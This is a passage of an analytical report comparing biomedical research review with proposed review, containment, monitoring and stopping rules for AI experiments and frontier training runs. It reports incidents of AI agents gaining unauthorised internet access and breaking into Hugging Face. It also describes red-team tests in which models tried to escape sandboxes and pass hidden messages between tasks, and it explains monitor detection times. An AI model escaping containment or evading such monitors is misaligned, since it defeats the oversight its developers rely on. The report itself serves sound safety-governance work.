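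IRBs have the same problem to a smaller degree. At Boston University, exempt studies took a median of seven days in the third quarter of 2026, compared with five for expedited ones. Indiana University reports that its IRB handled exemptions faster (9 to 13 days) than expedited reviews, but that in one quarter its expedited reviews took a median of 21 days, compared with 14 for full board reviews.

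The best-known example of slow expedited review comes from a study of nurses' working conditions by Elaine Larson of Columbia University and colleagues, who needed approval for the same protocol at 68 hospitals. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports a median of 30 days for expedited review and 25 for full board review, with individual hospitals taking anywhere from one day to 303. Marjorie Speers, who then directed the accreditation body AAHRPP, suggested that expedited review can be slower because an institution may give the work to a couple of overloaded people, and because someone deciding alone may be less confident than a whole board.

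This pattern doesn't always hold. Patel and colleagues followed 14 IRBs, 12 of which used expedited review, and approval took an average of 14 days across the whole group. Still, an AI company might save no time by giving its low-risk experiments to a single reviewer who is nervous and overworked.

Exemption saves the most time when researchers can decide for themselves whether their work is exempt, but they will sometimes get it wrong. In minutes from Dickinson College (2025), the biosafety committee told a researcher that a protocol filed under III-D belonged in III-E. That researcher had been too cautious, and others will err in the opposite direction. Committees also disagree with each other. Of the hospitals in Larson's study, 14 considered the study exempt and 12 sent it to the full board.

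People are more likely to agree on a tier if it depends on facts rather than judgement. A respondent to ABSA International's survey suggested a standard online tool in which researchers enter a biological agent's properties and receive a minimum containment level. The respondent wanted to stop managers from negotiating that level down to save money. An AI developer has a similar reason to let its automatic checks assign the tier.

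### Approving a range of experiments

A committee can approve a range by setting limits on the work and letting researchers do whatever they like within them. Suppose a laboratory wants AI agents to look for better ways to train small language models. Its protocol might set these limits for six months:

- **Model capability:** No model has more than 1 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) or beats a named public model on the developer's tests of hacking and dangerous biological knowledge.
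- **Data:** All training data comes from a list of approved datasets, none of which contains attack code or data on pathogens.
- **Tools:** Agents can edit the training code, start runs and read the results.
- **Network access:** The machines have no internet connection.
- **Computing:** The project uses at most eight GPUs at once, no run lasts more than 24 hours, and all runs together use at most 20,000 GPU-hours.

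These numbers are illustrative, and a real committee would have to justify its own. Within these limits, the agents could change the learning rate, add layers, mix approved datasets or repeat a run any number of times. The budget would cover 240,000 five-minute runs on one GPU, more than 300 times as many as in Karpathy's two-day session. The budget also limits what researchers can gain by splitting a large run into small ones.

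Software can check most of these limits before each run. The capability tests are harder to do before each run because they may take longer than a five-minute run itself. The laboratory could test only the versions its agents keep, which in Karpathy's case were about 20 of 700, and rely on the size and computing limits for the rest.

The protocol also needs rules for changes:

| Change | Who approves it | Examples |
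|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Nobody | A new learning rate; a deeper model with fewer than 1 billion parameters |
| Minor change | One reviewer | Another dataset of ordinary web text; 12 GPUs at once instead of eight, with the same total |
| Major change | The committee | Models of up to 7 billion parameters; a web search tool for the agents |
| New submission | The committee, after a fresh assessment | Training models to find security flaws; using the new methods in a frontier training run |

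Reviewers can distinguish minor from major changes as biosafety committees do. At UMass Dartmouth, an amendment is major if it significantly changes the protocol in a way that may increase the risk or require stronger containment. By that standard, adding four GPUs without raising the total computing budget is a minor change. Adding a web search tool is a major change because it allows a connection that the protocol had blocked. A new submission is appropriate when the original risk assessment no longer fits the work.

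Biosafety rules differ on which changes need approval. Oregon's guide requires researchers to report any change to the biosafety officer and get approval before making it. NIH's draft requires approval only for changes that could affect the original safety assessment. The draft's rule suits machine learning much better, because almost every machine learning experiment changes something.

However, the researcher then has to recognise which changes affect safety. Minutes from Rosalind Franklin University (2025) describe a laboratory that had begun using bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, although its protocol didn't mention them. A reviewer judged the risk insignificant, let the work continue under the existing protocol, and informed the committee without asking for a vote. The decision was quick and probably right, but the researcher had started before anyone checked. In the AI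 example, software could have blocked the equivalent run if the protocol had included the new material in the software's checks.

Suppose the project consists of 60 days of successive experiments and needs an initial approval, ten minor changes and one major change. A well-staffed internal review might take five days for the initial approval, four hours for each minor change and five days for the major one. If all work stops during each wait, the project loses 11.7 days, a slowdown factor of 1.19.

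Indiana's mean times for 2021–22 were about 62 days for a new protocol, five for a minor amendment and 21 for a major one. With those delays, the same project would lose 133 days, and the slowdown factor would be 3.2. The ten minor amendments would account for 50 of those days, even though Indiana usually handled such amendments in a day or two. Approving a range of experiments removes most of the requests, but the rest still need quick answers.

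Earlier decisions can speed up later ones. Under NIH's draft, the agency would publish its decisions to allow lower containment for dangerous agents, and a local committee could then approve the same work without asking NIH again. One respondent to ABSA International's survey wanted a searchable database of work that NIH had found safe, so that institutions wouldn't keep requesting the same approval. An AI developer could likewise turn an approved protocol into a template for other teams. Trade secrets would make it harder to share templates between companies, but companies could probably publish the limits without describing the experiments.

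### Features that would cost too much

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research, allows no amendment to a protocol without the research ethics committee's approval. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, because the protocol specifies doses and procedures in detail and changing them can hurt someone.

Requiring approval for every change would make a machine learning project impractically slow if its protocol specified every experiment in the same detail. Running five-minute experiments back to back for 60 days produces 17,280 runs. If each one needed an amendment, and each approval took only one day, the project would take more than 47 years. The same rule would cause little delay if the protocol set only limits, because few runs would then need an amendment.

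Monthly meetings are too slow for most machine learning work, and application deadlines add to the delay. In the calendar in *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) 2026*, applications are due three weeks before each meeting. If meetings are 30 days apart, an application ready on a random day waits an average of 36 days before the committee discusses it. There is also no November meeting, so a researcher who missed the 1 October deadline by one day would have waited 69 days, until 10 December.

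A committee can keep its monthly meetings if projects don't have to wait for them. Under NIH's draft, the members who review lower-risk work can approve it immediately, report it at the next meeting, and send difficult cases to the full committee. An AI developer could have one reviewer on duty at all times and use the meetings to check that reviewer's decisions and adjust the limits.

The 15 days of public comment required for III-A experiments would lengthen a 90-day frontier training run by 17%, which a developer might accept for an unusually dangerous project. The same wait before a five-minute run would multiply the total time by 4,321. Publication would also reveal the developer's plans to competitors, so a developer would probably resist it even for a frontier run.

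Waiting for confirmation of an exemption would also delay researchers too long. At Indiana's 2021–22 median times, the confirmation alone would take longer than many machine learning projects. Researchers could instead file a record and start work, and a reviewer could check a sample of the records later.

### Do surprising capabilities make risk tiers unreliable?

The main objection to risk tiers for AI is that they depend on predictions. A reviewer puts an experiment in a low tier because its result should be harmless, but a model may turn out to have abilities that nobody expected. For instance, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations hacked into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended.

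Biology has a similar problem. NIH admits in its guidelines that they "will never be complete or final" because nobody can foresee every experiment. Lingenfelter argues in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (2026) that biology changes faster than regulatory categories do, since a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. Regulators have kept risk tiers anyway, and some of their methods for handling surprises would also work for AI.

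One option is to revise the tiers. The 2024 revision of the guidelines moved West Nile virus into Risk Group 2, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety NIH Revisions*. Minutes from Indiana University (2025) record a plan to move one researcher's work on the virus that causes COVID-19 from a level 3 laboratory to level 2, without full committee review. But that plan came five years after the pandemic began. AI developers would have to revise their tiers much faster, and be ready to raise them as well as lower them.

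Another approach is to treat unfamiliar work as risky until someone has assessed it. A committee can't currently authorise an experiment that the NIH guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment. Under NIH's draft, an agent missing from the lists of dangerous microbes is also not automatically in Risk Group 1. The guidelines are not entirely consistent about this, since Section III-E is also the default tier for covered experiments that fit no other. For AI, the stricter default seems wiser because we have less experience of what can go wrong. It would slow down new kinds of experiments but not the ordinary ones that make up most of the work.

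NIH's draft also calls for caution with organisms assembled from several sources. Reviewers should first assume that each genetic sequence will function in the new organism as it did in its source, then ask whether the combination could be more dangerous than the separate parts. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that an agent can make full use of every tool it has. An agent with internet access would then belong in a higher tier even if it had never shown any hacking ability.

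Limits on what a model can access depend less on prediction than limits on its capabilities do. A model with no connection to the outside world can't do much damage there, even if it turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking. But the limit has to hold in practice, and it didn't for OpenAI's agents. That is a reason to monitor experiments and be able to stop them, as well as to review them beforehand.

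Limits on computing become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11%, so the same computing budget went about 12% further. Ten improvements of that size would make the budget go more than three times as far. The three-year approvals in NIH's draft would therefore be too long for this kind of work. Even a six-month approval should end early if a model exceeds the capability limit.

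Reviewing each experiment separately wouldn't solve the problem of surprises either. Suppose that one experiment in 10,000 is dangerous in a way that nobody could tell from its plan. If one approval covers 700 independent experiments, the chance of at least one such surprise is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 6.8%.

That figure is worrying, but 700 separate reviews would not change it, because by assumption the plans contain no warning. Separate reviews help only if earlier results reveal something about later experiments. A committee could get most of that benefit by looking at the results after every hundred experiments, or whenever a capability score jumps.

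The objection is strongest for frontier training runs, which are meant to produce abilities that no earlier model had. A small model, by contrast, usually resembles many earlier models whose abilities researchers have already tested. A low tier would make little sense for a frontier run, and it is practical for a developer to review each one individually because these runs last for months.

A harmless small experiment can also produce a method that is dangerous at a larger scale, since improvements can carry over to larger models, as Karpathy's did. Approval of the small runs should not cover using their results in a frontier run, so the example protocol requires a new submission for that step.

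## Which safeguards can work while experiments are running?

A committee that approves a range of experiments does not review most of them individually. Biomedical research also continues between committee approvals, and relies on containment, monitoring boards, stopping rules and incident reports during that time. These safeguards let an experiment start without a new committee decision. How much they slow research depends mostly on whether they add work once, continuously or with every experiment.

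### Costs paid once and costs paid per experiment

Suppose a safeguard takes time *F* to set up, slows all running work by a fraction *m*, and adds a fixed time *c* before each experiment. If *N* successive experiments each last *E*, the average time added per experiment is

*F*/*N* + *mE* + *c*.

If a laboratory spends 20 days isolating a group of computers and then runs five-minute experiments on them back to back, it completes 17,280 runs in the first 60 days of experiments, so the set-up adds an average of 100 seconds per run. After a year of experiments, it has completed 105,120 runs and the average has fallen to about 16 seconds. The set-up lengthens the year's work by about 5.5%, the same proportion that a 60-day wait adds to a three-year trial. Monitoring that slows training by 5% adds 15 seconds to each run.

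A one-minute check before every run adds a minute per run, however many runs there are. Over the same 105,120 runs, the checks would take 73 days, more than three times as long as isolating the computers.

### Containment levels

The NIH guidelines define four levels of physical containment, of which level 4 is the strictest. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design. At level 1, researchers decontaminate work surfaces daily and usually need no special containment equipment. At level 2, they use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure, for procedures likely to release the organism into the air. At level 3, they keep the doors closed during experiments and do all work with the organisms in cabinets or similar devices.

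Much of the cost of a level 3 laboratory comes before its first experiment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL3 ABSL3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023) requires the facility's design and procedures to be verified before it operates, and the facility to be tested every year and after any significant modification. Cleaning, training and protective clothing are continuing costs. But once the laboratory is running, a researcher can repeat an approved procedure without asking anyone.

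The AI equivalent would be a few levels of computer isolation. Ordinary company security might be enough for small experiments with familiar models. At a stricter level, the developer could limit who can start jobs and which data and tools the model can reach. The strictest level could have no connection to the internet or the company's other systems. Security engineers from outside the research team would build and test each level. As with the laboratory, most of the cost would come at the start, though moving data in and out could add some time to each experiment. The levels would also need retesting more often than a laboratory, because software changes far more often than a building does.

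In a biosafety level 3 laboratory, the airflow must not reverse if equipment fails. Isolated computers should likewise lose their connections when a control fails. NIH requires a low-risk experiment to follow level 3 practices if it shares a laboratory with level 3 work. Similarly, a developer that ran every experiment on its most isolated computers would impose their restrictions on thousands of harmless ones, so it would do better to keep separate machines for ordinary work.

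Containment can fail even when the design looks sound. NIH's first principle of containment is strict adherence to good laboratory practice, which depends on people's behaviour. In AI research, containment also depends on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation agents, for example, gained unauthorised internet access.

Someone also has to choose the biosafety level. The main American biosafety manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, and its core principle is risk assessment of each protocol.

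### Monitoring boards

Containment doesn't reveal whether an experiment is going badly. In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, checks for this by regularly reviewing the trial's data. It then recommends that the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, covers these committees in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

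The board can usually see which treatment each group received, while the sponsor and the IRB can't. It needs this information because many harms appear only when the groups are compared. One heart attack in an older participant is weak evidence about the drug, so the board has to compare the rates in the two groups. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, can be enough to implicate a drug, though.

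FDA advises that board members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for serving. However, the sponsor generally helps appoint them and can reject their recommendations. FDA requires a board only for certain emergency research conducted without consent, but strongly recommends one when participants are at risk of serious illness or death.

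A similar board could monitor a frontier training run. It could test the model every week with questions that the research team never sees, so that the team can't train the model to pass them. The developer would pay for the board, but some members should come from outside the company. The board would need members' time and computing for the tests throughout the run. Since training could continue while the board met, a dozen reviews in 90 days need not delay the run.

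Boards suit long experiments much better than short ones. FDA says a board may be impractical and add little if a trial enrols and follows its participants quickly. It suggests planned pauses, for example before raising the dose, or an independent monitor who can respond faster. An AI developer could pause before moving to a larger model or giving an agent a new tool. Three one-day pauses would lengthen a 90-day run by 3.3%. A board could not follow five-minute experiments individually, but it could look at the results of a whole project, as some boards do for all the trials of one drug.

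### A stopping rule for a trial and for a training job

The idea that a researcher must be ready to stop an experiment is older than monitoring boards. As Jordan recounts, the Nuremberg Code, written after the Second World War, requires the scientist in charge to end an experiment that is likely to injure, disable or kill a participant. With a stopping rule, researchers make part of that judgement in advance.

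FDA wants the board to agree on a written charter before it sees any interim results, and ideally before the first participant enrols. Otherwise, people who have seen the results might change the trial in ways that bias it. FDA says that stopping for harm usually requires less proof than stopping because a treatment works. But each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 400 patients in ten groups of 40. On standard treatment, 5% of such patients would have serious bleeding. The board will recommend a suspension if six or more patients in any group bleed seriously. If the drug adds no risk, each group has a 1.4% chance of triggering this rule, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten is about 13%. If the drug raises the risk to 20%, each group has an 84% chance of triggering it.

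Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning for 90 days. A separate program checks the job every minute and halts it if the agent tries to make a network connection that isn't on an approved list.

| | Drug trial | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Six serious bleeds in a group of 40 | One attempt to make an unapproved connection |
| Who checks | The monitoring board, after each group | A program, every minute |
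| Who stops the work | The sponsor, on the board's advice | The program |
| What stops | Enrolment and, if necessary, treatment | Training and the agent's use of tools |
| What people examine | Patients' records | Logs and the last saved copy of the model |
| Who may restart it | The sponsor, or FDA if it has ordered a hold | A reviewer outside the team, or the committee if the attempt was real |

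One attempt is enough for the training job because such an attempt, like Stevens-Johnson syndrome, should almost never happen by chance. Signals that are common in normal training, such as failed commands, would need a threshold based on their usual rate, as in the bleeding rule.

The developer can tolerate many more false alarms than the people running the trial can. If the 90-day job is checked once a minute and one check in 10,000 is a false alarm, the job will stop about 13 times. At five hours per stop, it loses 65 hours, or 3% of its length. The team can then continue from the last saved copy, whereas stopping a trial may deprive patients of a useful treatment and leave the trial's question unanswered.

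On a cluster of 10,000 chips, that 3% still amounts to 650,000 idle GPU-hours, and the team would soon want to loosen the threshold. This is a good reason to set the threshold beforehand and to require someone else's approval to change it. The protocol should also state which signals to record, what the program can shut down and how often it saves the model.

The program should stop the job without waiting for a person. The federal regulation *Review of ongoing investigations* (eCFR, 1987) requires a sponsor that decides its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to stop the trial as soon as possible, and within five working days at most. Those five days normally span a weekend, so about 2,000 five-minute experiments could run in that time. OpenAI has adopted an automatic pause rule.

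Stopping an experiment can itself do harm. When FDA puts a running trial on clinical hold, patients should come off the drug unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Halting a training job usually wastes only computing time, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a live system could leave it broken. The developer needs to work out a safe way to stop the agent before the agent starts.

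The committee also needs to decide who may restart work after an alarm stops it. A trial on clinical hold can resume only when FDA agrees, and FDA takes up to 30 days to review the sponsor's complete response. The research team shouldn't be able to restart its own training job either, since it wants the result. But a 30-day wait would lengthen a 90-day run by a third, and Karpathy's 58 hours of experiments would take more than 13 times as long. A reviewer on duty could instead have four hours to decide whether the alarm was false. If it was real, the committee would need to know the cause and what the team had changed to prevent a repeat before allowing a restart.

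Writing the rule takes effort once, monitoring takes continuous effort, and each alarm takes some more. None of this delays the start of an experiment.

### Incident reports

A stopping rule helps only the experiment it stops, unless other researchers hear what happened. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, which covers investigational new drugs, defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence associated with using a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The sponsor decides which events signal a potentially serious risk. According to Advarra's *Beginner’s Guide to IND Safety Reporting Under 21 CFR 312(c)*, the sponsor must tell all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of deciding that an event qualifies. Investigators at other hospitals can then use the report of one patient's reaction to protect their own patients.

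Laboratories must report dangerous accidents sooner than other problems. Institutions now have 30 days to report significant problems, but must immediately report a clear exposure at biosafety level 2 and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4, according to a comparison of the current and proposed rules by NIH (2026). Under NIH's draft policy, an institution would notify the agency of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. The draft reporting template from NIH (2026) includes a timeline, the root cause, the corrective actions taken and a schedule for any that remain. The institution would publish the report on its website, with trade secrets removed.

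The draft would require institutions to report some failures even when nothing escaped. At level 3, for instance, an institution would have to report an equipment failure that could have caused a release, even if the backup worked. It could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national centre. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or an environmental release. Without this kind of protection, institutions would have an obvious reason not to report near misses.

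An AI developer could copy most of this. If one network control failed but another blocked the connection, the team would report the failure to the company's safety office within hours. The office would warn other teams using the same software and send serious cases to an outside body that collected reports from several developers. A 15-day deadline would be too long inside the company, because other teams might repeat the mistake thousands of times in that period.

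Reporting takes time only when an incident occurs. If one run in 1,000 leads to a report, and each report takes ten hours, reporting adds an average of 36 seconds of work per run. Nobody has to wait for the report unless the incident also triggers a halt.

### Why dangerous experiments still need approval first

Monitoring does not catch every harm. Even when the drug in the example raised the risk of bleeding to 20%, each group had a 16% chance of not triggering the rule, and the rule would never detect liver damage. The training monitor would also miss an agent that did harm through an approved connection.

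Stopping an experiment also can't undo some harms, such as the death of a participant in a clinical trial. Similarly, if someone outside the company copies a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), halting the training job doesn't delete the copy.

A fast experiment may also be over before anyone responds. If an alert arrives at 11 p.m. and an engineer reads it at 7 a.m., 96 five-minute experiments could have run back to back. A program that halts experiments automatically can respond much faster, but if it checks only once a minute, it can still be almost a minute late.

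A reviewer can compare these times before the work begins. Let *t*₁ be the longest time from the first warning to its detection, *t*₂ the time needed to stop the experiment, and *t*₃ the time from the first warning to irreversible harm. Monitoring can prevent the harm only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *t*₃.

If a model's hacking ability grows over several weeks of training, weekly tests may be enough. But a check every minute is too slow if an agent could copy sensitive data to an outside server in 30 seconds. The developer must then decide in advance whether to rely on containment or not run the experiment. Often nobody knows *t*₃, which is a reason for more caution.

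Biology still requires advance review of its most dangerous work, despite these safeguards. In July 2026, the US government issued a policy for such research, which NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the policy's review board should normally make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials. A review that took the full 90 days would double the total time needed for a 90-day training run. An AI developer could reasonably want a faster committee, but if an experiment could do irreversible harm before anyone could stop it, detecting problems faster can't replace approval in advance.

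## What has advance review of AI work looked like in practice?

Stanford University and OpenAI have both required AI researchers to get approval before some of their work could go ahead. Stanford withheld grant money until a panel had reviewed the project. OpenAI is introducing reviews of its largest training runs. It also paused training twice in 2026 while it improved its safeguards.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

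Most AI research at Stanford never goes to an IRB, so Bernstein and colleagues used funding to make researchers take part in a review. Their Ethics and Society Review (ESR) worked with a university institute that funds AI research, and the institute did not release a grant until the project had completed the review.

Applicants submitted a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and what they would do about them. The institute judged the proposals on merit and sent the ESR only those it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. Some researchers then had to answer the panel's comments before the panel would recommend the grant.

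In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. (The paper's percentages fit 26 respondents, so 58% would be 15 people.) All respondents were willing to submit to the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

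Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of these said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to affect work still at an early stage. Five saw no effect on their design. The advice came too late for the last researcher, who had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

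These results are encouraging but weak. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few had applied to this programme because it included a review. The panel had also supported every project in the survey, and researchers who had lost a grant might have been less willing to come back.

Some of the changes were useful. One large project was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to build a system to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After several exchanges with the panel, the team's main new commitment was to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper. That seems a small gain. In an anonymous interview, one researcher, who may or may not have been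 on this team, said the final round felt like busy work.

The paper gives no turnaround in days. The institute had to leave extra time in its grant schedule for the review, but researchers could carry on with other funding, so a slow decision would not necessarily have stopped their work. The process probably took little effort. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, and nobody interviewed wanted a shorter statement. At a guessed two hours per reader per proposal, two readers for each of 41 proposals would need 164 hours in total, plus time for meetings and later rounds.

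A university can spend four hours reading about each project, but not about each of hundreds of short training runs. The ESR avoids this problem by reviewing projects rather than individual runs. After a project receives its grant, the panel plans to review it only once a year, through the annual report to the funder. In the slowdown formula, *k* then equals the number of successive experiments a team can run in a year.

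The panel would therefore miss anything that went wrong between reports. Its members most often raised harm to particular groups, followed by the choice of people involved in a project's design and the possibility of misuse. Reviewing these concerns would not establish whether an agent could escape from its test environment. The ESR is decent evidence that researchers will accept a light review once per project, but it offers little guidance on how to review an experiment that is dangerous to run.

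### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a review that covers dangers during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed.

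*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where a safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This argument is harder to make about a training run, because the run changes the model that the argument is about. OpenAI says its safety cases may not be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and treats them as a goal.

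卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in these steps:

1. The team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a run. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the team has to show how it checks the data and the scoring, including how it finds tasks on which the model could score well by cheating.
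2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. While the run is in progress, a monitoring system raises alerts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
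5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI immediately activates a plan for pausing every run that depends on it.

The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) adds that the company should be able to trace everything a misaligned model's output went into. This matters because stopping the model doesn't remove its output from, say, another model's training data.

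In late September OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect and expected to revise them. They show how the company thinks review should work, but they are not yet a record of reviews.

The dissenting report is a good idea, and biomedical committees could borrow it. IRB members may well find problems, but none of them has the job of arguing against the study. Someone who has to write the case against a training run can't assume that a colleague has checked the difficult part. However, the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI folded safety back into research in July, which may make it harder for the head of safety to refuse requests from the research side. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, objects that OpenAI's own staff decided how quickly to resume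 work on the models that had escaped.

Individual vetoes make approval stricter than it is on an IRB, where a majority is enough. They can also make it slower, because a run has to wait for the last person to decide. If each of three leaders independently has an 80% chance of deciding within two days, the chance that all three do is 51%. Each leader would need a deputy to decide in their absence.

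Suppose the dissenting report takes five days, the reply three and the leaders' decision two. Those ten days would lengthen a 90-day run by 11%. If the team wrote its safety case while engineers were still preparing the chips and data, much of the review could finish before the run was ready to start, and there might be no delay.

The guidelines are less clear about the many smaller experiments that lead up to a frontier run. If each experiment used a model with frontier capabilities, a strict reading could require a new safety case every time the team changed a setting. It would make more sense to write one safety case for a series of runs with the same safeguards, and update it if the model became much more capable or gained a new tool.

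### From research to staff use to release

A model can also become more dangerous when more people use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

This extends review to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied its risk assessment to models the company had released and, in some cases, to models it used internally. A model can do damage before it is released or used internally, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it has used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because that framework no longer fits the systems the company is building.

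This rule adds two reviews per model, one when it moves from research to staff use and one when it moves from staff use to release, however many experiments go into it. Even if each review took five days, the two would add only ten days to a project that takes many months. Release may be delayed further. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also has to go through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public.

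In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on limits that apply to every experiment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

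Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to interrupt even a five-minute run if someone notices the problem in time, but detection may take much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring system OpenAI announced in August is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

Monitoring also works only if someone has turned it on. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the model that broke into Hugging Face went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. Risk tiers can fail in the same way if reviewers underestimate a model. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. A fixed threshold leaves less room for optimism about a particular run, although someone still has to judge how capable the model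 is.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company also tested its isolation by having its strongest models attack the boundaries of its research environment. The models tried to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), find new paths to the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. A committee reading a research plan would have been unlikely to spot weaknesses like these. Attacking the environment is a better way to find them, and the developer can do it once for an environment that thousands of experiments will share, then repeat it when the software or the models change.

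### What the 2026 pauses say about delay

OpenAI's pauses give some idea of how much delay a frontier developer can tolerate. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold at the time, with no start date. OpenAI reported in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

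The 11-day pause would lengthen a 90-day run by 12%, and both pauses together would lengthen it by 28%. OpenAI kept developing frontier models despite these substantial delays, so a planned review of a few days should be bearable for a run of this length.

But the length of a pause is a poor estimate of the burden of routine review. One reason is that OpenAI spent the August pause strengthening its safeguards. Another is that both pauses interrupted work already under way, when chips and staff were committed to it. A developer can schedule a routine review while it is still preparing a run, so a day of review may well be less of a burden than a day of pause.

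In other ways, the dates of a pause understate the burden of routine review. They don't include the time teams would spend writing a safety case for run after run, or the time other staff would spend reading and criticising each one.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI also carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how models behaved, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead. This is a sensible way to use a delay, but slow review of small, contained experiments can hold up the research that a careful review of the large run depends on. Suppose a safety case depends on 30 successive one-day experiments. If each also needed a one-day review, the evidence would take 60 days to collect instead of 30, and the frontier run would start a month later.

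The pauses affected more than the training schedule. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that pausing hurt it competitively. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Losing experienced researchers could easily set a company back by more than two weeks, though nobody can know how many would have left.

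### Reviews triggered by what a model can do

Other developers have planned reviews that depend on a model's capabilities. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies. These policies called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions under which the developer would halt its work if its safeguards were inadequate.

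*All the lab's AI safety plans* describes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans as of 2025. Anthropic's plan included an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. High-risk cases could go to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an alert threshold would trigger a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve.

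This kind of review places very little burden on ordinary experiments, because councils never review small models that are nowhere near a threshold. Its weakness is that the developer finds out a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, after at least part of the training has happened. Testing frequently during training lets the developer find out sooner. In its guidelines, OpenAI instead asks for the argument before a run starts or continues, when the evidence about the finished model is weaker but there is more opportunity to prevent harm.

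OpenAI has since suggested that developers share a set of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* summarises, each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. One approval would cover all the work up to the next limit, which could be many thousands of experiments. Shared limits would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. The proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check, so it is too early to say how long a check would take.

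### The missing cost figures

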